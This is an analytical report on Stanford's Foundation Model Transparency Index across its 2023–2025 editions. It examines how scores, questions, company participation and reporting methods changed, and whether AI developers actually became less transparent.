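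Companies were more likely to describe their models' risks than to measure them. Twelve of the 14 described risks, and eight demonstrated them with examples. Only five published a proper evaluation of unintended harms such as bias, and four published an evaluation of deliberate misuse. Measuring risks takes longer than listing them, requires specialists, and may produce numbers that a company would prefer not to publish.

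Bommasani and colleagues mention another obstacle: in a large company, lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives may all have to agree before anyone can release information. Wan and colleagues report that companies set up internal procedures for this edition, which may have made that agreement easier to get.

### Where the 21 points came from

The 14 companies disclosed 233 new pieces of information. The journal version of *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 16.6 per company. Not every piece earned a point, and the new information raised a company's score by 14.2 points on average. Without it, the 2024 average score would have been 43.7.

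| Average score | Points | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, all ten companies | 37.0 | – |
| 2023, only the eight that returned | 39.4 | +2.4 |
| 2024, all fourteen, without new information | 43.7 | +4.3 |
| 2024, all fourteen, with new information | 57.9 | +14.2 |

The first 2.4 points reflect no change in anybody's behaviour. They appear as soon as Cohere and Inflection leave the 2023 average.

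The next 4.3 points are harder to assign. Some probably come from facts that were already public in 2023 but that the researchers had missed or found too indirect to count. AI21 Labs' report gives an idea of how many. Of its 75 points, 47 come from new disclosures and 28 from facts that were already public, compared with a total of 25 in 2023. So asking the company instead of searching its website added about three points, and some of those could be for documents it had published in the meantime. For OpenAI, the same comparison gives zero, because its only change from 2023 was a new disclosure. Two companies are a small sample, but neither case suggests that the first edition had overlooked much, whereas critics at EleutherAI had claimed a difference of 32 points for BLOOMZ.

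New models probably explain more of the rise. Five of the eight returning developers had a new flagship, and a new model comes with new documents. In 2023 the team had scored Amazon on a model in private preview. By 2024 Amazon was offering Titan Text Express through Bedrock, its platform for renting AI models, and had a user guide to cite. Part of its 29-point gain may come simply from having a product on sale.

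The newcomers may have pushed this part of the average up or down. About half of Aleph Alpha's and Writer's points came from new information. Without it, they would have scored roughly 37 and 28, no better than a typical company in 2023. The other four newcomers' scores without new information could have been higher.

The largest share, 14.2 points, is new information. That figure is about as reliable as the labels in the reports, which aren't perfectly consistent. In two cases, AI21 Labs' report cites the 2024 process as the source of an answer but marks the answer as not new. Errors like this could shift the split by a point or so but wouldn't change the overall pattern.

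AI21 Labs supplied about a quarter of all the new information in the edition and received about a quarter of the points awarded for it. New information added an average of 11.7 points to the other 13 companies' scores. That is still most of the rise, but one company's decision to answer nearly everything can noticeably raise an average across 14 companies.

The 14.2 points reflect facts that companies disclosed because the method changed. If the team had searched again, it would have found none of these facts, because companies had not published them. The scores don't show whether companies were becoming more open anyway. Bommasani and colleagues didn't think they were, writing that transparency in the field had been declining for years and was unlikely to recover soon. Some companies did later stop disclosing things they had revealed in these reports.

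### One model, two scores

Three companies kept the same flagship model in both editions, so a change of model cannot account for their gains. AI21 Labs gained 50 points with Jurassic-2, Meta six with Llama 2 and OpenAI one with GPT-4. All three had the same questions and the same amount of time to answer them, and were equally free to publish new information.

OpenAI newly disclosed whether it could detect text written by its model. It said that it had withdrawn an earlier detection tool because the tool was inaccurate, and that its current commitments covered only sound and images. It added that this "implies lack of ability to detect GPT-4 generated content". Developers can earn the point for this indicator by admitting that they have no such tool, so this admission evidently earned OpenAI the extra point.

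OpenAI kept to its 2023 position on nearly everything else. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), it got no point for the size of its training data, and the scorers quote the company citing the competitive landscape. The team had hoped that companies were silent only because nobody had asked them. That looks reasonable for AI21 Labs but mistaken for OpenAI, which had considered the question and refused.

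AI21 Labs may also have had more to gain from a high score than OpenAI did. It sells to businesses, and it said in its announcement that companies had been asking every supplier of language models for more transparency. A small supplier that wants large firms to trust it can use a high score in its sales pitch. OpenAI had the best-known product in the industry, and one more point would have won it few customers, if any. This is a guess about motives, but it explains the size of the gains better than the difficulty of the questions does.

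Meta's result is harder to interpret. It had led the first edition with 54 points out of 100, so it had less room to improve than AI21 Labs, but it could still have gained 46 points.

These three companies gained an average of 19 points, and the five with new flagships gained an average of 18.8. The match is probably a coincidence, because there were so few companies and one of them accounted for 50 of the first group's 57 points. Still, developers as a group did not need a new model to raise their scores.

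### Points for having no outside workers

The score for data labour, which had been among the most secretive areas, rose from 17% to 50%. Much of the rise came from Microsoft, Mistral and the StarCoder group, which stated that they had used no data labour from outside their own organisations. The published percentages imply that each got all seven points for this statement. The other 11 developers averaged 36%.

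If those three had scored like the rest, the overall average would have been about one point lower, so this accounts for only a small part of the 21-point rise. It did, however, add four or five points to each of the three scores.

These points follow the index's general rule of giving credit when a company plainly states that it does not do something. But the 50% is a misleading measure of how much companies reveal about the people they hire. Stability AI was the only developer that acknowledged using outside data labour and disclosed the wages. The others that used it did not disclose them, although several gave less specific assurances, such as that wages were above the local minimum.

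### Letting companies choose the model

These labour points also depend on which model the company submitted. A developer might use thousands of contractors to refine one model and none for another, and since 2024 it has been free to choose which to submit. The team could not check whether companies had followed its guidance on choosing a flagship, because outsiders don't know what a company spends on each model and cannot always tell which model a service uses. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that a company might pick the model it could be most open about.

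Some companies may have chosen models that would improve their scores. Microsoft chose Phi-2, a small model with public weights, and scored 62. Mistral chose a model with seven billion parameters, compared with Jurassic-2's 60 billion. Hugging Face raised its upstream score from 21 points to a perfect 32 by switching from BLOOMZ, a model for general text, to StarCoder, a model for writing code. These choices don't prove that the companies were trying to raise their scores, because small open models are also the easiest for developers to document and the ones they have the least commercial reason to hide.

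Companies that chose a small model with public weights did not always score well. Adept chose Fuyu-8B, which anyone could download, and earned one upstream point out of 32. OpenAI and Google submitted GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which were among their most important models, and finished near the bottom. Microsoft scored 62 with a small research model and Google scored 47 with one of the most capable commercial systems of its day, so the gap may have more to do with which models they submitted than with how open the two companies are.

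## December 2025: harder questions and fewer willing companies

The team released the third edition on 9 December 2025, more than a year and a half after the second. It had rewritten 91 of the 100 questions, and only half as many companies agreed to answer them as in the previous edition. The 13 companies it scored averaged 41 points. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

### Rewriting the questions

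The researchers drafted the new list between January and March 2025, then asked their advisory board and outside experts to review it. The reviewers included Nathan Lambert, who had co-written the most detailed critique of the first edition. Wan and colleagues count 55 new indicators and nine unchanged ones. The team made the other 36 by tightening, splitting or merging old ones.

Wan and colleagues wanted to stop giving points for uninformative answers, such as that a language model is capable of "text generation". Under the old rules, a developer earned a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, even if the description was incomplete. The 2025 edition requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically worked on in post-training, the later phase of training that adapts a general model to particular tasks. IBM earned the point by listing five: instruction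 following, reasoning, code, maths and safety. The new threshold isn't very high, but only seven of the 13 companies met it. The others tended to list what their models were good at without saying whether they had trained for it.

The team also split the old indicator on data sources into two more specific ones, on languages and subject matter. A developer now has to name every language that makes up at least 1% of its training text, give each one's share to two significant figures and explain how it identified the languages. In its report, which Stanford CRFM published, IBM put English at 80% of the documents that aren't computer code and French at 2.3%.

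Some thresholds hardly changed. The 2025 rule for data size is nearly the same as the one Stanford CRFM printed in IBM's 2024 report, except that developers should now leave out data they collected but didn't use. IBM's figure rose from 2.5 trillion tokens to 12 trillion.

Earlier editions had no clear standard for whether outsiders could repeat a company's tests. The new rules require open-source code and the prompts given to the model. IBM met this requirement for its capability tests by using public benchmarks that anyone can run with a free tool from EleutherAI. Only IBM earned a separate indicator for publishing code to train and run the model, although the published code doesn't have to match what the company uses internally. These changes bring the index closer to what its critics meant by transparency.

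On several topics where companies had disclosed nothing, the team asked for less. For example, developers now need to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, and the scorers were lenient about how companies ranked them. The questions are easier to answer, but the answers can leave out small sources that are very important. A collection of pirated books might fall outside the top five by volume and still be the data that matters in a court case.

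Other indicators cover practices that were rare or unimportant in 2023. They include the use of synthetic data, which developers generate with AI models, and agent protocols, which AI agents follow to exchange messages with other software. The team also matched its data questions to the EU AI Office's template for public summaries of training data.

A last group covers the company's plans for future models, who reviews a model before release, and how the company organises its staff. IBM reported that 26% of the people on its model team worked under the director for safety and 5% under the engineer in charge of training. AI21 Labs and Writer were the only other companies to publish an organisation chart.

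To make room, the team merged its questions about limitations, risks and trustworthiness, which partly answers the complaint that the index had split one topic into several points. It also replaced the indicators on whether a developer explains its enforcement decisions and lets users appeal with ones on how often the developer enforces its rules and how those rules differ between regions. This change is a loss for ordinary users, who have more reason to care about an appeal than about enforcement statistics.

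### Credit for explaining why an answer is missing

One change made points easier to get by giving developers credit for explaining that a supplier holds the missing information. The team also generally gives the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the developer makes that clear.

IBM licenses training data from four suppliers and said it pays three of them a licence fee. It said its contract with the fourth, Webhose, prohibited it from disclosing the payment terms, and it still received the point. In 2024, AI21 Labs had received no point for a similar answer about its data labourers.

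The rule is fair to companies that depend on a supplier, and the public learns who has the missing information. But companies sign these contracts themselves, so a company can agree to secrecy and still earn the point. The rule for data labour is even more lenient. A developer normally has to disclose the workers' pay, location and protections, but it can also earn the point by saying it isn't aware of them.

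This matters most for usage data. Writer earned all five points in this area and IBM four, although Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. Both companies explained that they lack this information because their business customers run the products. Writer's perfect score therefore probably reflects how well it explained the missing data more than how much the public now knows.

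The scorers were sometimes inconsistent about accepting explanations in place of missing information. The indicator on how well a developer's safety training works normally requires test results from before and after that training. IBM answered that it doesn't test the earlier version, because the benchmarks don't suit a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, and it was given the point. It gave the same answer for the next indicator, on whether outsiders can reproduce the results, but scored zero because the exception there was narrower. Wan and colleagues list IBM among three companies that publish evaluations of their safeguards' effectiveness, although IBM said it hadn't compared results from before and after the training.

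### Seven of 23 companies take part

In late April 2025 the team asked 23 companies to prepare reports. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. All seven had taken part in 2024, when Bommasani and colleagues received reports from 14 of the 19 developers they contacted. According to Stanford CRFM, participation fell from 74% to 30%.

Wan and colleagues count ten companies that neither took part nor received a score, but they name only nine. 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined, and Zhipu AI and Stability AI didn't reply.

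The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index reports three of the reasons companies gave for declining to take part, without naming the companies. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer. Another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, which is hard to reconcile with the results, since the three highest scorers all sell to businesses. A third said its team was too busy, which is easier to believe because companies had four weeks, or six with an extension, to answer 100 mostly new questions and get the answers approved internally.

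The missing companies make the edition less informative. Microsoft and Stability AI had scored at or above the average in 2024, and Nvidia and Apple are among the largest technology companies. The StarCoder group, which came first in 2024, was also absent. The team left out developers that aren't companies and those that hadn't released a foundation model in 2025.

In 2024 a company could avoid a low score by not taking part. In 2025 the researchers scored six companies that had not submitted reports. They chose Anthropic and xAI because their models were among the most capable, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney because it makes images, and Mistral to represent Europe. xAI had received no score in 2024 because it declined to take part. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined in 2025 and were not scored.

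### Searching with an AI agent

For these six companies, the team returned to its 2023 method and gathered public information itself. It searched company websites, model cards, research papers, code repositories and reports to regulators. A Chinese-speaking researcher did an extra round of searching for Alibaba and DeepSeek.

The researchers also built an AI agent, a program in which a language model (here, Anthropic's Claude 4) plans and carries out its own searches. For each indicator, they gave the agent the definition, the scoring rules and an example of a good answer. It could run up to ten web searches, restricted to the company's own sites and pages, and read any PDFs it found. It then returned its evidence, noted what was missing, and suggested a score of zero or one with a justification. The researchers used the evidence but decided every published score themselves.

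Members of the team then compared what the agent had found with what they had found, indicator by indicator.

| Indicators | Agent found more (average per company) | Researchers found more (average per company) |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Model | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Downstream | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| All 100 | 13.0 | 8.0 |

The agent did better overall for five of the six companies and tied with the researchers on Alibaba. Wan and colleagues think the pattern reflects where companies put their information. Facts about training tend to be deep inside a few long documents, which the humans read more carefully, while policies and product details are scattered over many web pages. The agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, and it often took an expert to tell the difference.

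The comparison shows that careful people miss a lot, though it is limited because the team was judging its own work and extra information on an indicator doesn't always mean an extra point. The scorers in 2023 had no agent to help them, so they probably overlooked some policies and product pages too, although the companies' own reports a year later suggest that the companies lost few points as a result. There is no obvious sign that the agent, which used an Anthropic model, favoured Anthropic. It found extra information on 13 indicators for Anthropic, exactly its average for all six companies.

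Companies that did not take part could still contest their provisional scores. Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to the reports the team wrote about them.

### The ranking

Stanford CRFM (2025) lists the flagship models and who prepared each report. Wan and colleagues classify companies by customer, and they count a company as serving both markets if it offers a consumer app on the Google Play Store and its own service for developers to run its flagship model.

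| Company | Flagship model | Weights public? | Report prepared by | Main customers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | Company | Businesses | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | No | Company | Businesses | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Yes | Company | Businesses | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | Team | Both | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | Company | Both | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | No | Company | Businesses | 39 |
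| OpenAI | o3 | No | Company | Both | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Team | Both | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | Company | Consumers | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Yes | Team | Both | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | No | Team | Both | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | No | Team | Consumers | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | Team | Both | 14 |

One passage in the December 2025 version of the paper also lists scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average of 40.69. Wan and colleagues published the paper in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2026.

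The overall average describes the field poorly. Without IBM, it would be 36. The scores fall into three groups: the top three companies average 78, the next seven 36 and the last three 15. AI21 Labs, the lowest of the top group, scored 20 points more than Anthropic, the highest of the middle group. The middle group includes all five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum.

IBM was the only company to earn six of the indicators. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) credits it with describing its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it and with giving outsiders access to the data. Both disclosures are real but more limited than this suggests. The outsider with access is Schellman, an independent firm that audits IBM's compliance with an international standard, and IBM does not release the data to the public. IBM's list of datasets also includes some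 that it compiled itself and keeps private, so nobody outside IBM could rebuild the whole collection. The rules don't require a developer to share internal data to earn this point.

IBM's score of 95 also comes from reporting on a small model. IBM named Granite 3.3 as its flagship, but most of its training figures are for Granite 3.0 8B, an earlier eight-billion-parameter version. It reported building that model on 768 Nvidia H100 chips over 120 days, using 832,102 chip-hours. Running continuously, 768 chips would use that many chip-hours in about 45 days. Writer's 2024 report contained a similar mismatch.

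### Where companies still disclose little

| Group of indicators | Average points | Share of points earned | Lowest and highest company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream (34) | 9.2 | 27% | 0 and 34 |
| Model (30) | 13.8 | 46% | 5 and 28 |
| Downstream (36) | 17.8 | 49% | 7 and 33 |

Upstream scores were the lowest and the most varied. Midjourney and Mistral earned no upstream points, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI earned three or fewer. Copyright lawsuits and fierce competition help explain why most companies say little about how they build models, but they don't explain why a few companies answer nearly everything.

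Training data was again the worst area. Companies earned 15% of the points for describing the data's size, languages, subject matter and availability, and eight of the 13 earned none. They earned 31% for explaining how they had acquired the data. Only IBM named the suppliers of its licensed data, although journalists had reported many deals between AI companies and publishers.

Companies earned 26% of the points for computing power. Nine named the owner of the computers, which is easy when a company owns them. Only IBM and Writer, whose models were fairly small, disclosed how much computation the final training run had used and what their models had cost. IBM estimated $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final run of pre-training, the main phase of training. Writer put its total at $7–8 million, mostly for computing. Wan and colleagues report that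 the developers whose models probably used the most computing power, based on estimates from the research group Epoch AI, disclosed the least about it.

Stanford HAI reported that ten companies disclosed nothing about the energy use, carbon emissions or water use of training their models. The exceptions were IBM, Writer and Meta. IBM estimated that training Granite 3.0 8B took 757 megawatt-hours of electricity and 2.1 million litres of water and emitted 295 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Meta estimated Llama 4's emissions at 1,999 tonnes based on where it used the electricity, and at zero after counting the clean energy it had bought to match. Some companies instead publish an estimate for a single prompt, which leaves out training. Readers can't calculate the total for all prompts from that estimate without knowing how many there were.

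Companies also disclosed little about what happens after a model's release. They earned 25% of the points for usage data and 29% for impact, which in this edition covers the customers and products that rely on a model. Anthropic did better than most on usage because it had published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude and a study of the work people use it for. Several companies, including Google, Amazon and Meta, didn't explain in their privacy policies whether deleting a user's data also removes it from the training data.

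Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself. The basic indicator in this area requires all of several facts, so a company that describes its model's inputs and outputs but doesn't disclose the model's size earns no credit for it.

Test results were much easier to find, but hard to check. Every company except Midjourney published evaluations of its model's capabilities, while only AI21 Labs and IBM gave outsiders the means to repeat them. Even IBM did not earn the point for disclosing overlap between training data and test questions. It said that it had not measured this for Granite 3 but would do so for Granite 4. High capability scores help sell a model, and a company gains little by publishing a figure that might cast doubt on them.

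Risk evaluations can harm a company more, because they may help someone sue it. Nine companies listed the risks they had considered, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for them before release and published the results when the model came out.

Companies scored highest on information that customers need or lawyers want on record. They earned 75% of the points for helping customers use a model safely and 69% each for the release process and usage rules. Every company published a log of changes to its model and a list of forbidden uses.

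### Comparing groups of companies

The researchers compared companies by whether they release their weights, whom they sell to and where they are based. With 13 companies, one unusual score can create or hide a difference between groups, so this table gives the group averages with and without IBM, calculated from the published scores.

| Group | Companies | Average | Average without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
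| Weights public | 5 | 50.0 | 38.8 |
| Weights not public | 8 | 34.9 | 34.9 |
| Sells mainly to businesses | 4 | 68.0 | 59.0 |
| Serves both markets | 7 | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| Serves mainly consumers | 2 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Based in the United States | 9 | 43.0 | 36.5 |
| Based elsewhere | 4 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Company prepared its report | 7 | 54.1 | 47.3 |
| Team prepared the report | 6 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

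Open developers score an average of 15 points higher than closed ones, but only four points higher if IBM is excluded. Their scores also vary widely. IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which make some of the most widely used open models, average 30. Knowing only that a company has released its weights is therefore little help in predicting its score.

The difference by type of customer is larger and better supported. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses demand more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model, whereas a person using a chatbot has little use for a list of data sources. This is plausible, and IBM does advertise Granite as a model companies can trust. However, all four business-focused companies prepared their own reports, while only three of the other nine did. Among companies that prepared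 their own, the business-focused ones still average 68, against 36 for Google, OpenAI and Meta. Amazon sells to businesses but scored only 39, so most of this gap comes from the other three business-focused companies.

Being American seems to matter very little. The US companies lead by about seven points, or by one if IBM is excluded. The team also prepared the reports for three of the four foreign companies, and reports prepared this way tend to score lower. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed information that is hard to find through English Google searches, and that some indicators may assume Western practices. For example, a Chinese developer might work with its government through channels that the indicators don't cover. Alibaba and DeepSeek received the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators, which may reflect shared conditions in China, but two companies are too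 few to tell.

The gap between reports by companies and reports by the team is 29 points. A company can reveal facts that no search would find, which matters most for the upstream indicators. On 59% of those, only companies that wrote their own reports earned the point. The companies that stayed out may also be more secretive. To test this, the researchers looked at six indicators that depend on something a company must already have made public, such as its weights or terms of use. Companies that prepared reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. This suggests that the companies that took part were already somewhat more open, though six indicators can't show how much of the 29-point gap comes from that.

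## Why the average fell from 58 to 41

Most of the 17-point fall came from changes in which companies the team scored. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell by only six points. That six-point fall is hard to interpret because the questions changed, all nine companies submitted a new model, and two of them stopped writing their own reports. The group averages that follow were calculated for this report from the published scores.

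### The nine companies scored in both years

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
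| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Team |
| **Average** | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** | |

Seven companies lost a total of 102 points, 66 of them from Meta and Mistral, while IBM and Writer together gained 47. With so few companies and such large changes, the average depends heavily on who is in the group. It would have fallen by 10.8 points without IBM and by 2.3 without Mistral.

The median fell further than the average, from 55 to 41, because IBM's score of 95 raises the average but barely affects the median. The scores also spread out. Wan and colleagues point out that Meta and IBM were four points apart in 2024 and 64 points apart a year later.

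All nine companies had replaced their flagship models, so nobody can compare two scores for the same product, as was possible with GPT-4 and Llama 2 in 2024. Companies also got no credit in the 2025 edition for what they had published about their old models. AI21 Labs' 2024 report on Jurassic-2 is still online, but the company had to publish the same kinds of facts about Jamba 1.6 to earn the points again. A company's score may therefore have dropped only because it said less about its new model than about its old one, even if it took nothing down.

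### Newcomers and leavers

| Companies in the average | Average | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 scored in 2024 | 57.9 | – |
| The nine that the team scored again, in 2024 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| The same nine, in 2025 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| All 13 scored in 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

About half of the fall comes from the four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which averaged 21.5. They may be very secretive, but they have no earlier scores, so their results aren't evidence that any company became more secretive. If the 2024 index had included these four with the same scores, that year's average would have been 50 instead of 58.

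The five companies that left had averaged 62.6, higher than the average of the nine that stayed. They were the StarCoder group (85), Aleph Alpha (75), Microsoft (62), Stability AI (58) and Adept (33). Microsoft's refusal and Stability AI's silence in 2025 might suggest they had become less willing to disclose, but nobody knows what they would have scored.

The median for all the companies fell even more than the average, from 57 to 35. The same arrivals and departures affect it, so using it instead of the average doesn't solve the problem.

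### Who wrote the report

In 2024 every company wrote its own report, while in 2025 the team wrote six of the 13. The average for company-written reports went from 57.9 to 54.1, a fall of less than four points. The other 13.5 points of the headline fall appear only after adding the six reports that the team wrote. (This is a second way of dividing up the same 17 points, so the two breakdowns shouldn't be added together.)

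Seven companies wrote their own reports both times. Their average barely moved, from 56.0 to 54.1, but this hides two very different groups.

| Companies | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Writer (wrote their own both times) | 60.0 | 83.5 | +23.5 |
| AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI (wrote their own both times) | 54.4 | 42.4 | −12.0 |
| Anthropic and Mistral (wrote their own only in 2024) | 53.0 | 32.0 | −21.0 |

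The last row is a poor measure of how many points a company loses by not writing its own report, because it averages losses of five and 37 points.

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* combines passages that the team found in public documents with replies from the company. According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic replied on 27 indicators that the information is proprietary and that it withholds it to protect its competitive position and intellectual property. That is half as many as the 54 indicators on which it earned nothing. Google and Amazon wrote their own reports, in which Google acknowledged withholding information on 30 indicators and Amazon on 33. Anthropic had evidently read the questions and decided not to answer many of them, so a better search would not have gained it those points. Its score also fell by about as much as Google's, five points compared with six. Wan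 and colleagues say they can't tell whether Anthropic put more or less effort into the index than in 2024.

Mistral is a more plausible example of a company that lost points because it didn't write the report. It earned 15 upstream points in 2024 and none in 2025. Seven of the 15 were apparently for stating that it had used no data labour from outside the company, which few developers would announce unless asked. But Mistral also switched from a small model with public weights to a larger closed one, and companies usually disclose less about such models. The scores don't show how much of the loss each explanation accounts for.

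It is just as hard to tell how much of the 29-point gap in 2025 between company-written and team-written reports came from facts that only a company could supply, and how much came from the general secrecy of companies that stayed out. New information added 14.2 points to the average score in 2024, and a similar gain in 2025 would explain about half of the gap. But the gain could easily have been different in 2025, because the new questions cover more things that companies don't normally publish, such as organisation charts.

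Wan and colleagues checked for general secrecy with six indicators that depend on things that are already public: the model's weights, code for training and running it, a change log, terms of use, guidance on responsible use, and whether users can see the intermediate text a model generates before its answer. On these, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, against 3.5 for the others, or 76% against 58%. If the same 18-point gap held across all 100 indicators, general secrecy would explain more than half of the 29 points.

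But the test is too small to support that estimate, because the evidence of greater secrecy rests mostly on five missing points across two indicators. Every company earned the points for terms of use and a change log. Only IBM earned the point for code, and the companies that wrote reports released their weights at a similar rate to those that didn't (three of seven and two of six). So most of the gap must come from the other two indicators. The averages imply that the seven companies that wrote reports earned all 14 available points on these, while the other six earned seven of 12.

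Companies that didn't write a report could also take part by replying to their draft scores. Companies' replies raised the 2025 average by almost ten points, from about 31 to 41. A company that didn't reply had less chance of a good score, whatever it had published.

### Why nobody can subtract the effect of harder questions

Wan and colleagues don't score the same companies on both the old and new lists of questions, which would be the obvious way to correct for the change. Scoring the 2024 reports on the new list wouldn't produce fair scores, because companies wrote those reports to answer the old questions. They would do badly simply because nobody had asked them about organisation charts or the AI agent protocols they support.

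A company could lose points without disclosing any less because the 2025 list combines some of the old indicators. In the old list, which Bommasani and colleagues print in full, a model's inputs, outputs, components, size and architecture were worth one point each. In the 2025 list, all five together are worth one point, so a company that discloses only inputs and outputs now earns nothing instead of two points.

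The new list also combines what used to be separate indicators for data workers' wages, locations and labour protections. In 2025 the scorers wrote that Anthropic had provided "significant information" about protections for its data workers, but they gave it a zero because it hadn't disclosed their pay. They also gave it a zero on data-processing methods. Its documentation said that these included removing duplicates and classifying material, and the scorers objected that the word "including" left it unclear whether the list was complete.

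Other changes made points easier to earn. In 2024 no developer got the point for disclosing statistics on where in the world people use its model. The company Writer got it in 2025, when companies could earn points by explaining that someone else holds the information. This rule probably helped raise Writer's downstream score, which rose by 11 points and made up most of its total gain of 16.

The team also gave companies an example of a good answer to each question for the first time. Wan and colleagues report that nearly all of IBM's answers follow the format of these examples. This is legitimate and makes the reports easier to compare, but some of IBM's 31-point gain may come from knowing exactly what the scorers wanted.

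The new list lowered some companies' scores and probably raised others'. No single adjustment would correct every company's 2025 score, and the average effect on the nine companies could be large or quite small.

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of points that companies earned fell by similar amounts in all three groups of indicators, from 46% to 27% for upstream, from 61% to 46% for model and from 65% to 49% for downstream. These figures aren't directly comparable across the two years either, because the groups no longer contain the same indicators. For example, the team moved terms of use and change logs from the downstream group to the model group, and every company earned both points in 2025.

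Nine indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues use them to examine how companies' answers changed, but they give examples rather than an average. An average would be useful, though it would rest on only 81 decisions for the nine companies and wouldn't show much about the other 91 indicators. Even scores on closely matched indicators can rise while the total falls. For example, two of the nine companies (Meta and Mistral) submitted a model with public weights in 2024, and three (AI21 Labs, IBM and Meta) did in 2025.

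Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that revising an index complicates comparisons over time. They cite the Human Development Index, a ranking of countries that was revised several times in the 1990s and 2000s, largely because of academic criticism, and note that it is still among the most trusted indexes of its kind. This precedent is a good defence of rewriting the questions, since the old ones gave points for some nearly useless answers, but it doesn't justify presenting the 17-point fall as a measure of how companies changed.

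### Did transparency decline?

Stanford HAI announced the results under the headline "Transparency in AI is on the Decline". Wan and colleagues also write in the paper's abstract that the progress of 2024 has deteriorated, citing the fall in the overall average. They are more careful in the body of the paper, where they explain that different questions, companies, reporting methods and models may all have contributed. They compare the nine returning companies to remove the effect of scoring different companies. Stanford CRFM also states on the index's website that not every company became less transparent.

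The evidence does support a weaker version of the headline. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports both times, five lost points. Harder questions might account for all of Amazon's two-point drop and Google's six-point drop. They are a less convincing explanation for OpenAI's 14-point drop and especially Meta's 29-point drop, because all four companies faced the same new list. Some companies also stopped disclosing specific facts they had given for earlier models, which no change in scoring can explain.

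Companies were also less willing to take part, although the published figures exaggerate this. The share of companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%, but the team had contacted a different and longer list of companies, including several that had never taken part. Of the 14 developers that wrote reports in 2024, the team contacted at least 11 again. Seven of them agreed, while Anthropic, Mistral, Microsoft and Stability AI did not.

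The paper's claim that scores have returned to their 2023 level needs a similar correction. The overall averages are close, at 37 in 2023 and 41 in the latest edition, but the team has scored only six companies in all three editions, and their results differ.

| Companies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs and Amazon | 18.5 | 58.0 | 52.5 |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 44.5 | 51.8 | 38.3 |
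| All six | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |

The six companies together kept about seven of the 18 points they had gained. AI21 Labs and Amazon, which had started very low, account for all of the remaining gain. The other four now average six points less than in 2023, when they had no chance to add new information. Anthropic's score is ten points higher than in 2023 and Google's is one point higher, so the decline among these four comes entirely from Meta and OpenAI, which had been the two highest scorers of the six.

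## What each company added or withdrew

Six companies have a score in all three editions. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. AI21 Labs went from second-last to first.

| Company | Flagship models, in order | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2, Jurassic-2, Jamba 1.6 | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, Claude 3, Claude 4 | 36 | 51 | 46 |
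| Google | PaLM 2, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Gemini 2.5 | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Titan Text, Titan Text Express, Nova Premier | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-4, o3 | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | Llama 2, Llama 2, Llama 4 | 54 | 60 | 31 |

The team scored all six companies on new models in 2025. A company may have lost a point because it stopped disclosing something, because it switched to a model it is more secretive about, or because the researchers made the question harder. The next table sorts the best-documented losses by cause. "Withdrawn" means that a company published a type of information about its old flagship model but not about its new one. The company didn't necessarily delete anything.

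| Company | Published about an earlier flagship | Published about the 2025 flagship | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Computation, training time, electricity, emissions | None of these | Withdrawn |
| AI21 Labs | Amount of training data | The model's size instead | Withdrawn, perhaps by mistake |
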